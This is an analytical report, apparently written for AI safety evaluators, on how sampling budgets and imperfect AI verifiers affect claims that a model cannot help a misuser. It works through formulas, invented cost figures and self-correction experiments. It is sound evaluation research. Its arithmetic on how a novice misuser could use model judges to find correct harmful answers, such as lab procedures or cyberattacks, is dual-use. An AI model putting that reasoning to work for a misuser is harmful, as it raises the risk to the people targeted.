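# Can AI models check outputs for a misuser who cannot? Verifiers and the sampling budget in claims about what a model cannot do

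## Why the number of attempts depends on who can check them

Before an AI developer releases a new model, its staff, and often outside evaluators, test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer systems or misusing biology. If the model does badly on these tests, the risk assessment may contain an inability claim, which is a statement that the model cannot do a task or cannot help a given kind of user do it. Developers can rely heavily on such a claim, because a model too weak to help attackers needs no safeguards against them.

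*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to structured arguments that an AI system is safe, describes the usual way to argue that a model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. A red team, people playing the attacker, works out how users could cause such outcomes with an unrestricted model. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out the real plans. Developers train the model directly on those tasks and show that it still fails. The conclusion holds only if the training brings out what the model can do and the red team finds harmful strategies about as well as real users would. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives an illustrative sketch that splits the claim into separate capability "red lines", with test evidence that the model stays below each one. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers relied mainly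 on arguments of this kind in 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still includes among its examples the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm.

What a model cannot do always depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the image of a ladder. A state programme or a trained expert already has much of the ladder, and a model adds some of the missing rungs, so the same model creates very different risks with different users. The user considered here has harmful aims and few rungs. This person can question a model all day and may still not know which answers are right.

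### Counting attempts

A language model usually gives a different output each time it runs on the same prompt, so it may fail a task nine times and solve it on the tenth. Anyone claiming that a model "cannot" do a task must therefore choose a sampling budget, the number of attempts the model gets before they conclude that it can't. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, does not specify that number in its guidelines for drawing out a model's full abilities.

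The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues introduced it in their paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) recounts. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of about 18%, and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. It needs 35 attempts to have better than even odds of producing at least one correct answer. Evaluators could therefore report either 2% or 87% for the same model on the same task, depending on how many attempts they allow.

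Coverage is the share of tasks in a set for which at least one attempt is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how it rises with the number of attempts. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also note that any model which gives every possible text some non-zero probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. A model could therefore nearly always produce a correct answer eventually, so a claim that it cannot do a task has no definite meaning unless the claim specifies how many attempts the model gets.

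The formula describes one task with one value of p, and applying it to an average of p over many tasks can badly overstate coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard. The solve rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a model that solves two tasks in a hundred every time and never solves the other ninety-eight averages 2%, and its coverage after 100 attempts is still 2%. Anyone who quotes the 87% should know whether the 2% is the solve rate for the task in question or an average over tasks.

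Small samples cause an error in the other direction. It is tempting to make a few attempts, take the observed success rate as p and put it into the formula, but *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) notes that this estimate is biased. The bias runs low. An evaluator who makes ten attempts with the 2% model will see no success at all about 82% of the time, and will then calculate a pass@100 of zero. The estimator from the Codex paper avoids this. The evaluator draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

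pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random batch of k attempts contains none of the correct ones. A claim about 100 attempts thus takes at least 100 attempts to support, and preferably many more: the 2% model fails 100 times in a row about 13% of the time.

### Finding the right answer in the pile

A pass@100 of 87% means that at least one of 100 attempts is probably correct. It is the user's own chance of success only if somebody can pick out a correct answer. On average, only two of the 100 answers are correct. A user who cannot tell which they are and acts on one at random succeeds 2% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

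Brown and colleagues distinguish coverage, which is whether any attempt is correct, from what they call precision, which is how often a verifier can identify the correct attempt. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt, such as a software test, a person, another model or the real world. How good a verifier the user has depends heavily on the task.

The results of some tasks can be checked automatically, for example by running a program's tests or putting a formal proof through a proof checker. Extra attempts at these tasks lead directly to extra successes. When Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open coding model, 250 attempts instead of one at repairing real software faults, the share it repaired rose from 15.9% to 56%, as checked by the software's own unit tests. Many cyberattacks are similar, because the attacker can tell whether they got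 in. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests models on cyber tasks, argues that a success rate of 1% or 2% is no evidence of inability under such conditions. Irregular divides the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. On one of its challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On another, where each run could take up to ten times as many steps, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $965 per success, which plenty of criminals can pay. Irregular concedes that this reasoning is weaker where a failed attempt alerts the defender or closes off the route, because the attacker then needs a high chance of success within a few tries.

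On other tasks, the user can check the outputs. Someone who wants a convincing letter in their own language can read ten drafts and keep the best, so the sampling budget depends on how many drafts they are willing to read. An expert can check far more kinds of output than a novice. The same model with the same pass@100 therefore helps the expert more, even apart from what the expert already knew.

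That leaves tasks that nobody can check cheaply. A written laboratory procedure can look fine to a layperson and plausible to a specialist, and only materials, equipment and time at the bench will settle whether it works. CSIS draws the same contrast between fields: AI training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding, while progress in the life sciences still generally depends on access to materials and laboratories. Irregular's arithmetic extends naturally to this case by adding the price of a check to the price of an attempt:

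expected cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / p

With p at 2%, attempts at $1 and free checks, a success costs $50. If each check takes $1,000 of laboratory work, a success costs $50,050, and nearly all of it goes on finding out that answers were wrong. (The figures are made up, but any large gap between the two prices gives the same picture.)

### The case for a small budget, and its weak premise

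An evaluator can base an inability claim on the fact that the model is rarely right and the misuser can neither tell right answers from wrong ones nor afford to test each one in the real world. The misuser's chance of success is therefore close to pass@1, and crediting them with 100 attempts would overstate the danger by a factor of more than forty.

The argument is logically sound, and the purpose of evaluations gives it some support. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to know that they have elicited all of its capabilities. For misuse, however, they accept that evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit. A correct answer that no relevant human could ever recognise would seem to fall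 outside those capabilities.

By contrast, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect a model's mean and maximum scores to be the most informative results in most cases. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, they suggest that the maximum may deserve disproportionate weight, since a single dangerous output could have significant consequences. This is clearly right for a user who knows enough to recognise that output, but less clearly so for a novice, who gets the best answer mixed in with the rest and with nothing to mark it. The maximum does at least show that the run contains an answer worth finding.

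The premise that users must find a good answer alone is the most open to attack, because a person who can ask a model for 100 answers can also ask a model which is best. Barnett and Thiergart require evaluators in any misuse evaluation to be better than potential attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, and they give an example of how much tools can matter. On one class of software vulnerability, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of cases in the original benchmark. With better supporting software from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An AI verifier is another such tool. If attackers use one and the evaluators didn't, the evaluation will underestimate what attackers can do with the model.

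The small budget is therefore justified only if an AI verifier cannot make a hard-to-check task behave like one whose result shows whether the attempt succeeded. Whether it can is an empirical question. An imperfect verifier could still matter, but if it accepts some wrong answers, it limits the success rate however many attempts the misuser makes.

### Kinds of AI verifier, and two different gaps

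The misuser's easiest option is self-verification, in which a model judges its own attempts without any outside source of truth. This costs little and requires no new access, but a false belief that led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. A second model that is stronger or trained on different data may not share that belief. In both cases the verifier is an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to check outputs.

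Asking one judge the same question five times is much weaker than pooling the verdicts of several models. According to an analysis in *FUSE* (2026), repeated calls to a single verifier average out the randomness in its verdicts but do not change its underlying accuracy. The paper also cites an earlier finding that five verdicts from a strong verifier typically do no better than one. Separate models can also make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. The benefit of a panel therefore depends on how much its members' errors differ, which cannot be inferred from the number of members.

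The user's verification gap measures how much a user could gain from being able to check a model's answers. It is the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct, minus the chance that the user acts on a correct one. If a model is right on 2% of attempts and its user cannot judge the answers, then after 100 attempts there is an 87% chance that at least one answer is right but only a 2% chance that the user acts on a right one. The gap is therefore 85 percentage points.

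The generation-verification gap belongs to the model. It is the amount by which a model's accuracy improves when its own judgments select among its attempts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for any pair of a generator f and a verifier g:

gap(f, g) = J(f, after selection by g) − J(f)

Here J is average accuracy, and selection can be as simple as discarding every attempt that g scores below some threshold. The verifier g can be the generator f itself, which is self-verification, or a second model. The gap can be zero if the verifier's scores carry no information, or negative if they favour wrong answers. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, because a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

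Suppose the 2% model grades its own 100 attempts and keeps a handful, of which on average 10% are right. The generation-verification gap is then 8 points. A novice who acts on one of the kept answers succeeds 10% of the time instead of 2%, so 77 of the original 85 points remain. For an expert who could already recognise the right answer, the model's grading only saves time.

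## How much an imperfect verifier can recover

If a model is right 2% of the time and makes 100 attempts, a user who cannot recognise a correct answer has a 2% chance of ending up with one, and a user who always can has an 87% chance. An AI verifier puts its user somewhere in between, depending mostly on two rates. The true-accept rate t is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false-accept rate f is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. f is different from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which can be far higher.

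### The success formula and its ceiling

Iyengar calculates the success rate for a user who draws N attempts, runs the verifier on each one, and acts on one of the accepted answers, picked at random. If the verifier accepts nothing, the user gives up, and that counts as a failure.

An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, where p is the model's success rate on a single attempt. It is both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts an attempt with probability

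s = a + f(1 − p)

It rejects all N attempts with probability (1 − s)^N, so the user has something to act on with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted answer is correct with probability a/s, however many others the verifier accepted alongside it. Multiplying the two gives

success after N attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar's own proof gives each attempt a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and has the user take the first accepted arrival, which amounts to picking an accepted attempt at random. For an attempt that arrives at time u, the probability that it is correct and accepted and that the verifier accepted nothing earlier is a(1 − su)^(N − 1). Summing this over the N attempts and integrating over u gives the same formula. This proof also covers a user who mixes attempts from several models.

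As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays fixed. The success rate therefore levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling, while coverage keeps climbing towards 100%. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ceiling for a user who draws answers one at a time and stops at the first one the verifier accepts. Raising the success rate above a/s requires a better verifier or a better model.

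The ceiling is hard to see at small budgets. With a single attempt, the success rate is exactly a, whatever the false-accept rate. Iyengar shows that false accepts can lower the success rate by at most N × f × (1 − p), compared with a verifier that has the same t and never accepts a wrong answer. For the 2% model with t at 90% and ten attempts, the success rate would be 16.6% with a verifier that never accepted a wrong answer and 15.9% with f at 1%. With f at 50%, the success rate has already reached its ceiling of 3.5%.

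### The ceiling as odds

The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The first factor is the odds that an unchecked answer is right. The second is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The model that is right 2% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 49. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, it multiplies those odds by nine, so an accepted answer has a 15.5% chance of being right (odds of 9 to 49).

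Most of the answers that verifier accepts are wrong, even though it judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right, and it accepts 18 of them. The other 980 are wrong, and it accepts 98 of those. So 98 of the 116 answers it accepts, or about 84%, are wrong.

For an accepted answer to have even odds of being right, f has to fall to tp/(1 − p), which is about 1.8% here. The verifier has to accept wrong answers about as rarely as the model produces correct ones. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, f has to be below 0.1%. Inability claims are usually about tasks on which models rarely succeed, so the user has fewer correct answers to find and needs a much stricter verifier to find them.

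Lowering f can improve the odds much more than raising t. Cutting f from 10% to 1% improves them tenfold, and cutting it further improves them more. Raising t from 90% to the maximum of 100% improves them by only a ninth.

Small error rates are also hard to measure. If a verifier accepts none of 20 wrong answers in a test, its false-accept rate f could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 2% model with t at 90%, the ceiling could then be anywhere from 12% to 100%. Showing that f is below 1.8% takes about 160 wrong answers with no false accepts.

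### The effective sampling budget

Evaluators choose a number of attempts, so it helps to express a verifier's value in attempts too. The effective sampling budget is the number of perfectly checked attempts that would give the same success rate as unlimited attempts checked by the imperfect verifier. It is the k that solves

1 − (1 − p)^k = a/s

which works out as

k = ln(1 + odds at the ceiling) / −ln(1 − p)

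When p is much smaller than f, the verifier's false accepts far outnumber the model's correct answers. The left side of the first equation is then close to kp and the right side is close to pt/f. The p cancels, so k is close to t/f. In this case, an evaluator can estimate the budget fairly well from the verifier's error rates alone.

The measure and the figures below are this report's own calculations, based on Iyengar's formula, and nobody has observed them in an experiment. They assume that p is 2% and that t is 90% for the three imperfect verifiers.

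| Verifier | t/f | Precision ceiling | Effective sampling budget | Model attempts per accepted answer | Real-world trials per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| f = 50% | 1.8 | 3.5% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 28 |
| f = 10% | 9 | 15.5% | 8.3 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| f = 1% | 90 | 65% | 52 | 36 | 1.5 |
| Perfect | unlimited | 100% | unlimited | 50 | 1 |

A user whose judge accepts half of all wrong answers (f = 50%) does no better with unlimited samples than a user with a perfect checker and fewer than two attempts. When f is 10%, the user's actual success rate is 15.5%, but an evaluator would report 2% by assuming one attempt and 87% by assuming 100. When f is 1%, t/f overestimates the equivalent number of perfectly checked attempts, giving 90 instead of 52, because false accepts are no longer much more common than correct answers.

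Users with a lower f need more attempts to get within a tenth of their ceiling. It takes 4 attempts when f is 50%, 19 when f is 10% and 82 when f is 1%, so only a user with a good verifier has much reason to sample heavily. After 100 attempts, the best of the three imperfect verifiers gives 61%, which leaves 26 points of the original 85-point verification gap.

(Readers may meet a similar name in Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Their "effective number of samples" is about how precisely repeated attempts pin down a model's average accuracy. It has nothing to do with verifiers, and they treat verifier error as a separate limit.)

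### When the user can try answers in the world

So far the user has acted on one answer and stopped. A user who can try an accepted answer, see it fail and go back for another will eventually find one that works. The expected number of real trials is the inverse of the ceiling, s/a. It is 50 without a verifier and falls to about 28, 6.4 and 1.5 with the three imperfect verifiers in the table.

The verifier doesn't save any model attempts. The expected number rises slightly, from 50 to about 56, because the verifier throws away one correct answer in ten. What it does is replace expensive trials with cheap verdicts. Irregular's cost per success, extended once more, becomes

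expected cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a verdict)/(tp) + (cost of a real trial) × s/a

At the same invented prices of $1 for an attempt and $1,000 for a laboratory check, a success cost $50,050 without a judge. Adding a judge at $1 per verdict lowers that to about $28,300 with f at 50%, $6,600 with f at 10% and $1,700 with f at 1%. The judge with f at 50% cuts the cost nearly in half, even though it moves the ceiling by only 1.5 percentage points.

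The two ways of measuring a verifier fit together neatly. A user who can afford r real trials succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − a/s)^r = 1 − (1 − p)^(kr)

so each trial of a vetted answer is worth k trials of unvetted ones. Five trials with the 10% verifier are worth about 42 unvetted trials and give a 57% chance of success. Five trials with no verifier give less than 10%.

Which measure matters therefore depends on the consequences of a failed trial. If one failure alerts the defender, injures the user or uses up the only batch of material, r is 1 and only the precision ceiling matters. If a failure takes an afternoon and some money, the ceiling makes the risk look smaller than it is, and the evaluator should look at the number of trials and total cost instead. The 10% verifier is useless to someone who needs high confidence of being right the first time, but it cuts the expected work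 by a factor of almost eight for someone with a workspace, spare money and no deadline.

### What a wrong answer costs

A failed trial can also leave the user worse off than not trying. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this by assigning the user a value of 1 for a correct answer, −C for acting on a wrong one, and 0 for doing nothing.

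If p is known and fixed, the user should act whenever the odds at the ceiling exceed C. With f at 10%, these odds are 0.18, so acting makes sense only if a failure loses the user less than 18% of what a success gains. With f at 1%, the loss can be up to 1.8 times the gain. The number of attempts doesn't affect this decision, because every accepted answer has the same odds of being right.

It starts to matter once the user does not know how hard the task is for the model. Stroebl and colleagues represent this with two kinds of task. In their main example, fitted to one small model's results on coding problems, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and the model gets them right 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones.

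A rejection is now evidence that the task is hard. The chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. Their equations give an 84% chance that an answer accepted on the first attempt is right. That chance falls to 58% if the first acceptance comes on the second attempt, and to 42% if it comes on the third. The verifier is no less accurate on later attempts, but the tasks still unsolved by then are mostly ones on which the model produces errors.

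The best number of attempts is therefore finite even when attempts are free. Across the costs plotted for this example, from 0.7 to 2 times the value of a success, the best number is at most three. At ten times the value, it is zero.

That zero is little comfort, because it describes what a well-informed user ought to do. A misuser with no answer key doesn't know f, may badly overrate the judge, and may not care much about the harm a failed attempt does to others. Such a person acts anyway and usually fails, but the ceiling still gives their chance of success.

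### Asking again

If one judge isn't good enough, a misuser can ask several, which would help a great deal if the judges' errors were independent. A majority vote of three such judges, each with t at 90% and f at 10%, would act as one judge with t at 97% and f at 2.8%. That would raise the ceiling for the 2% model from 15.5% to 41%. Requiring all three to agree would raise it to 94%.

Real judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own propensity q, the probability that any one call to a judge accepts it. Calls on the same answer are independent once q is fixed, but a persuasive wrong answer has a high q and will keep passing. As the number of votes grows, majority voting accepts almost every answer with q above one half and rejects almost every answer with q below it, whether or not the answer is correct.

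Whether that helps depends on which kind of acceptance grows faster. Write T₁ and F₁ for the true- and false-accept rates with one call, and Tₘ and Fₘ for the rates with a majority of m calls. More votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when

Fₘ/F₁ > Tₘ/T₁

Iyengar gives an invented example in which adding votes makes the verifier worse. The model is right 40% of the time. Judges always accept nine correct answers in ten and never accept the tenth, so t is 90% for any number of votes. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive, and each call accepts them three times in four. The other 40% are clumsy, and each call accepts them one time in twenty. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. With a very large number of calls, the majority accepts every persuasive wrong answer and no clumsy one, so f rises from 47% to 60% and the ceiling falls from 0.561 to 0.500.

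A panel can still help when it raises the false-accept rate f. If the wrong answers stay the same but each call accepts any given correct answer 60% of the time, t rises from 60% with one call to 100% with unlimited calls. That outweighs the rise in f, and the ceiling climbs from 0.460 to 0.526. Anyone who wants to know whether a panel helps has to measure both rates on answers they already know to be right or wrong.

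Shared errors also set a minimum for f. If every judge always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, a panel that requires unanimous approval cannot get f below 5%. For the 2% model, this caps the success rate at 29%, however many judges vote and even if they accept every correct answer, compared with the 94% that three independent judges would have achieved. Substantial overlap is normal. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten LLM judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

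The user can't detect the problem by looking at the votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a panel that is unanimously wrong looks exactly like one that is unanimously right. Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem holds that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided they vote independently and each is right more often than not. When voters' errors overlap, they are unanimously wrong more often than independent voters would be, so a user who assumes independence will trust unanimous votes too much.

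The problem is worse when correct answers are rare. Suppose five independent judges, each right 80% of the time, all approve an answer. If correct and incorrect answers were equally common beforehand, the answer is 99.9% likely to be correct. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the same five approvals raise the probability to 95%. That is still high, but it depends entirely on the judges being independent, and actual judges are not.

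Sasahara and colleagues also note that honest disagreement is informative. In a panel of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when the vote splits eight to six. A careful misuser could accept only answers with lopsided votes, in effect using the margin as a score.

### Taking the top score

Many verifiers give a score, so the user can keep the highest-scoring of N answers. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the success rate converges to the share of answers at the top of the scale that are correct. This limit does not depend on the average error rates t and f.

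Dorner and colleagues put the same result in terms of the ROC curve, a standard plot of a test's true-accept rate against its false-accept rate as the passing mark moves from impossibly strict to completely lenient. At the strict end both rates are normally zero, and the slope of the curve there replaces t/f:

odds in the limit = p/(1 − p) × slope of the ROC curve at the origin

If some correct answers score higher than any wrong answer can, the limit is 100%. The same limit applies to a user who sets a very high passing mark and keeps drawing until an answer clears it. If the curve is concave (roughly, if the share of correct answers never falls as the score rises), that user also does at least as well as the one who picks the best of a fixed batch, for the same average number of attempts.

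This lets a user who can make many attempts get more from a mediocre judge. Suppose a strict setting accepts only 30% of correct answers but just one wrong answer in a thousand. Then t/f is 300 and the ceiling for the 2% model is 86%, though each accepted answer takes about 143 attempts. A judge's error rates at its default setting can therefore understate how much it helps a persistent user.

They can also overstate it, because the top of the scale may be worse than the middle. The usual summary of a scoring judge is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one (counting ties as half). According to Dorner and colleagues, this area and the model's own accuracy fully determine the success rate of someone who picks the better of two answers. They don't determine what happens with a hundred. Here are three invented judges, each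 checking the 2% model:

| Judge | Area under the curve | Best of 2 | Best of 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only a pass or a fail, with t at 90% and f at 10% | 0.90 | 3.6% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Gives 80% of correct answers a score no wrong answer gets, and cannot tell the rest from wrong ones | 0.90 | 3.6% | 80% | 100% |
| Ranks almost everything perfectly, but gives top marks to 5% of correct and 5% of wrong answers | 0.95 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2% |

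With the last judge, success rises to about 13% at 17 attempts and then falls almost to where it started. It falls because a larger batch is more likely to contain one of the wrong answers that the judge scores highest. Dorner and colleagues prove that extra attempts can lower success in this way only if the ROC curve is not concave. A user who knew the curve's shape could discard the answers with suspiciously high scores, but drawing the curve requires answers already known to be right or wrong, which the novice misuser does not have.

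Nor can anyone reliably find the limit by extrapolating from small budgets. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any success rates observed up to a given budget are compatible with an eventual success rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. Even with a concave curve, early results generally cannot rule out an eventual rate of 100%. They checked their formulas by scoring 1,000 answers to each of a few school mathematics questions. On one question, several verifiers performed almost identically when choosing the best of up to three answers, but diverged when choosing from more. So if an AI verifier provides little benefit when choosing among five attempts, that is very weak evidence about its benefit with five hundred.

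Some users will skip the judge and take whichever answer the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick show that this converges to the model's most common answer, so more attempts make failure more certain on any problem where that answer is wrong. On a task with a 2% success rate, the correct answer is the most common only if each wrong answer appears less than 2% of the time. The user must also be able to tell whether two answers match, which is easy with numbers but hard with ten-page procedures.

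### What the formulas assume

All of these results assume that attempts at a task are independent, which is probably their weakest assumption. A model with a false belief repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and a verifier that accepts it once will probably accept it every time. Iyengar acknowledges that duplicates are outside the theory and may bias its predictions, especially with many attempts. Repeated mistakes could also make the estimates of real-world trials too low. After a failed trial, the next accepted answer may contain the same mistake in different words, so the expected number of trials could easily be much higher than 6.4.

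The worked figures also assume that p is 2% on the task in question. If 2% is an average over tasks of varying difficulty, the figures are too high. Bay and Yearick prove that such variation always lowers coverage. It also lowers the average ceiling on precision for any verifier that accepts correct answers more readily than wrong ones. For the model that always solves two tasks in a hundred and never the others, that ceiling is 2% with any verifier, because a verifier cannot find answers that the model never produces.

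Variation in f has the opposite effect and is easier to overlook. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers on every task has the same average f as one that accepts none on nine tasks in ten and all of them on the tenth. With p at 2% everywhere and 100 attempts, users of the first verifier succeed 15.5% of the time and users of the second about three-quarters of the time. An evaluator who puts the average f into the formula could badly underestimate the second group's success. In practice p, t and f vary together, as Iyengar finds with real judges, so the net error can be in either direction. It is safest to compute the ceiling for each task and then average.

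Theory that allows for verifier errors is recent. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the subject as largely absent from the literature and names only a few exceptions, including work by Dorner and colleagues. The formulas above assume that each attempt is right or wrong as a whole and that a failed trial reveals nothing except that it failed, so they don't cover a user who learns from failure. A person who sees where a procedure broke down can tell the model, which may raise p above 2% on the next attempt.

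## Experiments in which a model checks its own answers

The formulas so far take a verifier's true- and false-accept rates as given. Researchers can measure both on tasks with known answers, including when a model checks its own answers, which is the misuser's easiest option. In 2023, several papers claimed that a language model could find and fix mistakes in its own work. Within about a year, other researchers had identified the source of most of the reported gains.

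### Gains that came from an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran two of the experiments with optimistic results. The model answers a question, reviews its answer, writes feedback, and answers again using the feedback, for up to two rounds. In the original experiments, software compared each answer with an answer key hidden from the model and stopped the process as soon as they matched, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the process with this check and then without it, leaving the model to decide whether to keep its answer.

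| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two reviews, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49% | 59% | 43% |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, CommonSenseQA is multiple choice, and HotpotQA has questions that require several facts, which the models here had to recall. The GPT-3.5 snapshot dates from June 2023, and GPT-4 was run in August 2023.

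Without the answer key, all the gains disappeared. Huang and colleagues then tried GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) and Llama-2-70b-chat (2023) with three review prompts. After two reviews, Llama-2 had lost at least 20 percentage points on both mathematics and commonsense questions. GPT-4-Turbo lost between half a point and three points, but this is best read as no change, because it answered only 200 questions per benchmark and half a point is one question.

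The multiple-choice gains were even less impressive than they look, because blind guessing with the answer key would have produced similar or larger ones. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who learns that an answer is wrong and then guesses up to twice among the other four ends up right half the time. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first, so guessing this way would have brought it to 87.9%, close to the reported 89.7%. GPT-4 would have reached 91%, but it actually reached 85.5%.

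The answer key was a perfect verifier, so the early experiments measured something close to pass@3. The column without the key shows the results a user would have got.

Huang and colleagues found two other sources of inflated results. The first was comparing methods that use different numbers of answers. In one method, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers and then revise. With three copies of GPT-3.5 (a March 2023 snapshot) and two rounds of debate, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.7% to 83.0%. But the debate used nine answers, and taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. The second source was a poor first prompt. In one writing task the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original instructions didn't clearly say that it had to use all of them. With those instructions, self-review raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%.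 When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft included 81.8% of the concepts, and self-review lowered that to 75.1%.

### Puzzles with many wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions and easy mathematics problems give little evidence of how well a checker works. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) chose harder problems that have many possible wrong answers but that a short program can check. They gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, 100 problems of each of four kinds. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring requires assigning colours to points so that no two linked points share a colour. Blocksworld requires a sequence of moves that restacks some blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the words disguised.

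GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate query. If it accepted the solution, the process stopped. Otherwise, its criticism and all the earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique loop | Most common of 15 answers | 15 fresh attempts, perfect checker | GPT-4's true-accept rate | GPT-4's false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
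| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 28% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 40% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 42% | 68% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 4% | 9% | 3% | 0.5% |

Self-critique made results worse on three of four tasks. On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions and, if anything, accepted wrong ones at a slightly higher rate. Its objections often cited links between points that weren't linked.

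The two Blocksworld rows are the most revealing because GPT-4's true-accept rate fell from 85% to 3% when the words were disguised, even though the checking procedure stayed the same. In both versions, the checker follows the moves one at a time and sees whether each is allowed. People who expect self-checking to work often argue from complexity theory that checking a solution to many kinds of puzzle takes far less computation than finding one. Stechly and colleagues reply that this is irrelevant to a model that works mostly by retrieving something similar from its training. The results on the disguised puzzles are good evidence for their view, at least for GPT-4.

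However, a loop can fail even when its verifier is informative. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted correct answers 7.6 times as readily as wrong ones. Under the precision-ceiling formula, a user who draws fresh attempts and acts on an accepted one would succeed up to 29% of the time, compared with 5% for an unchecked answer. That figure is too high because it assumes that all the puzzles are equally difficult. Suppose instead that GPT-4 solves 30% of the puzzles one time in six and never solves the rest. This would fit the 28% it reached with 15 attempts and a perfect checker, but it is too pessimistic, since GPT-4 reached 42% with 25 attempts. Even under this assumption, the ceiling is 18%, six times what the loop achieved.

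There are two likely reasons for the shortfall, and the experiment cannot separate them. Inaccurate criticism in the prompt may have steered later attempts away from the right answer. Or GPT-4 may have been worse at rejecting its own mistakes than the table indicates, since Stechly and colleagues measured its error rates on a larger collection of proposed solutions. A misuser can avoid the first problem by asking again in a new conversation, but not the second, so an evaluator who cites the 3% as proof that self-checking is useless is assuming the second explanation.

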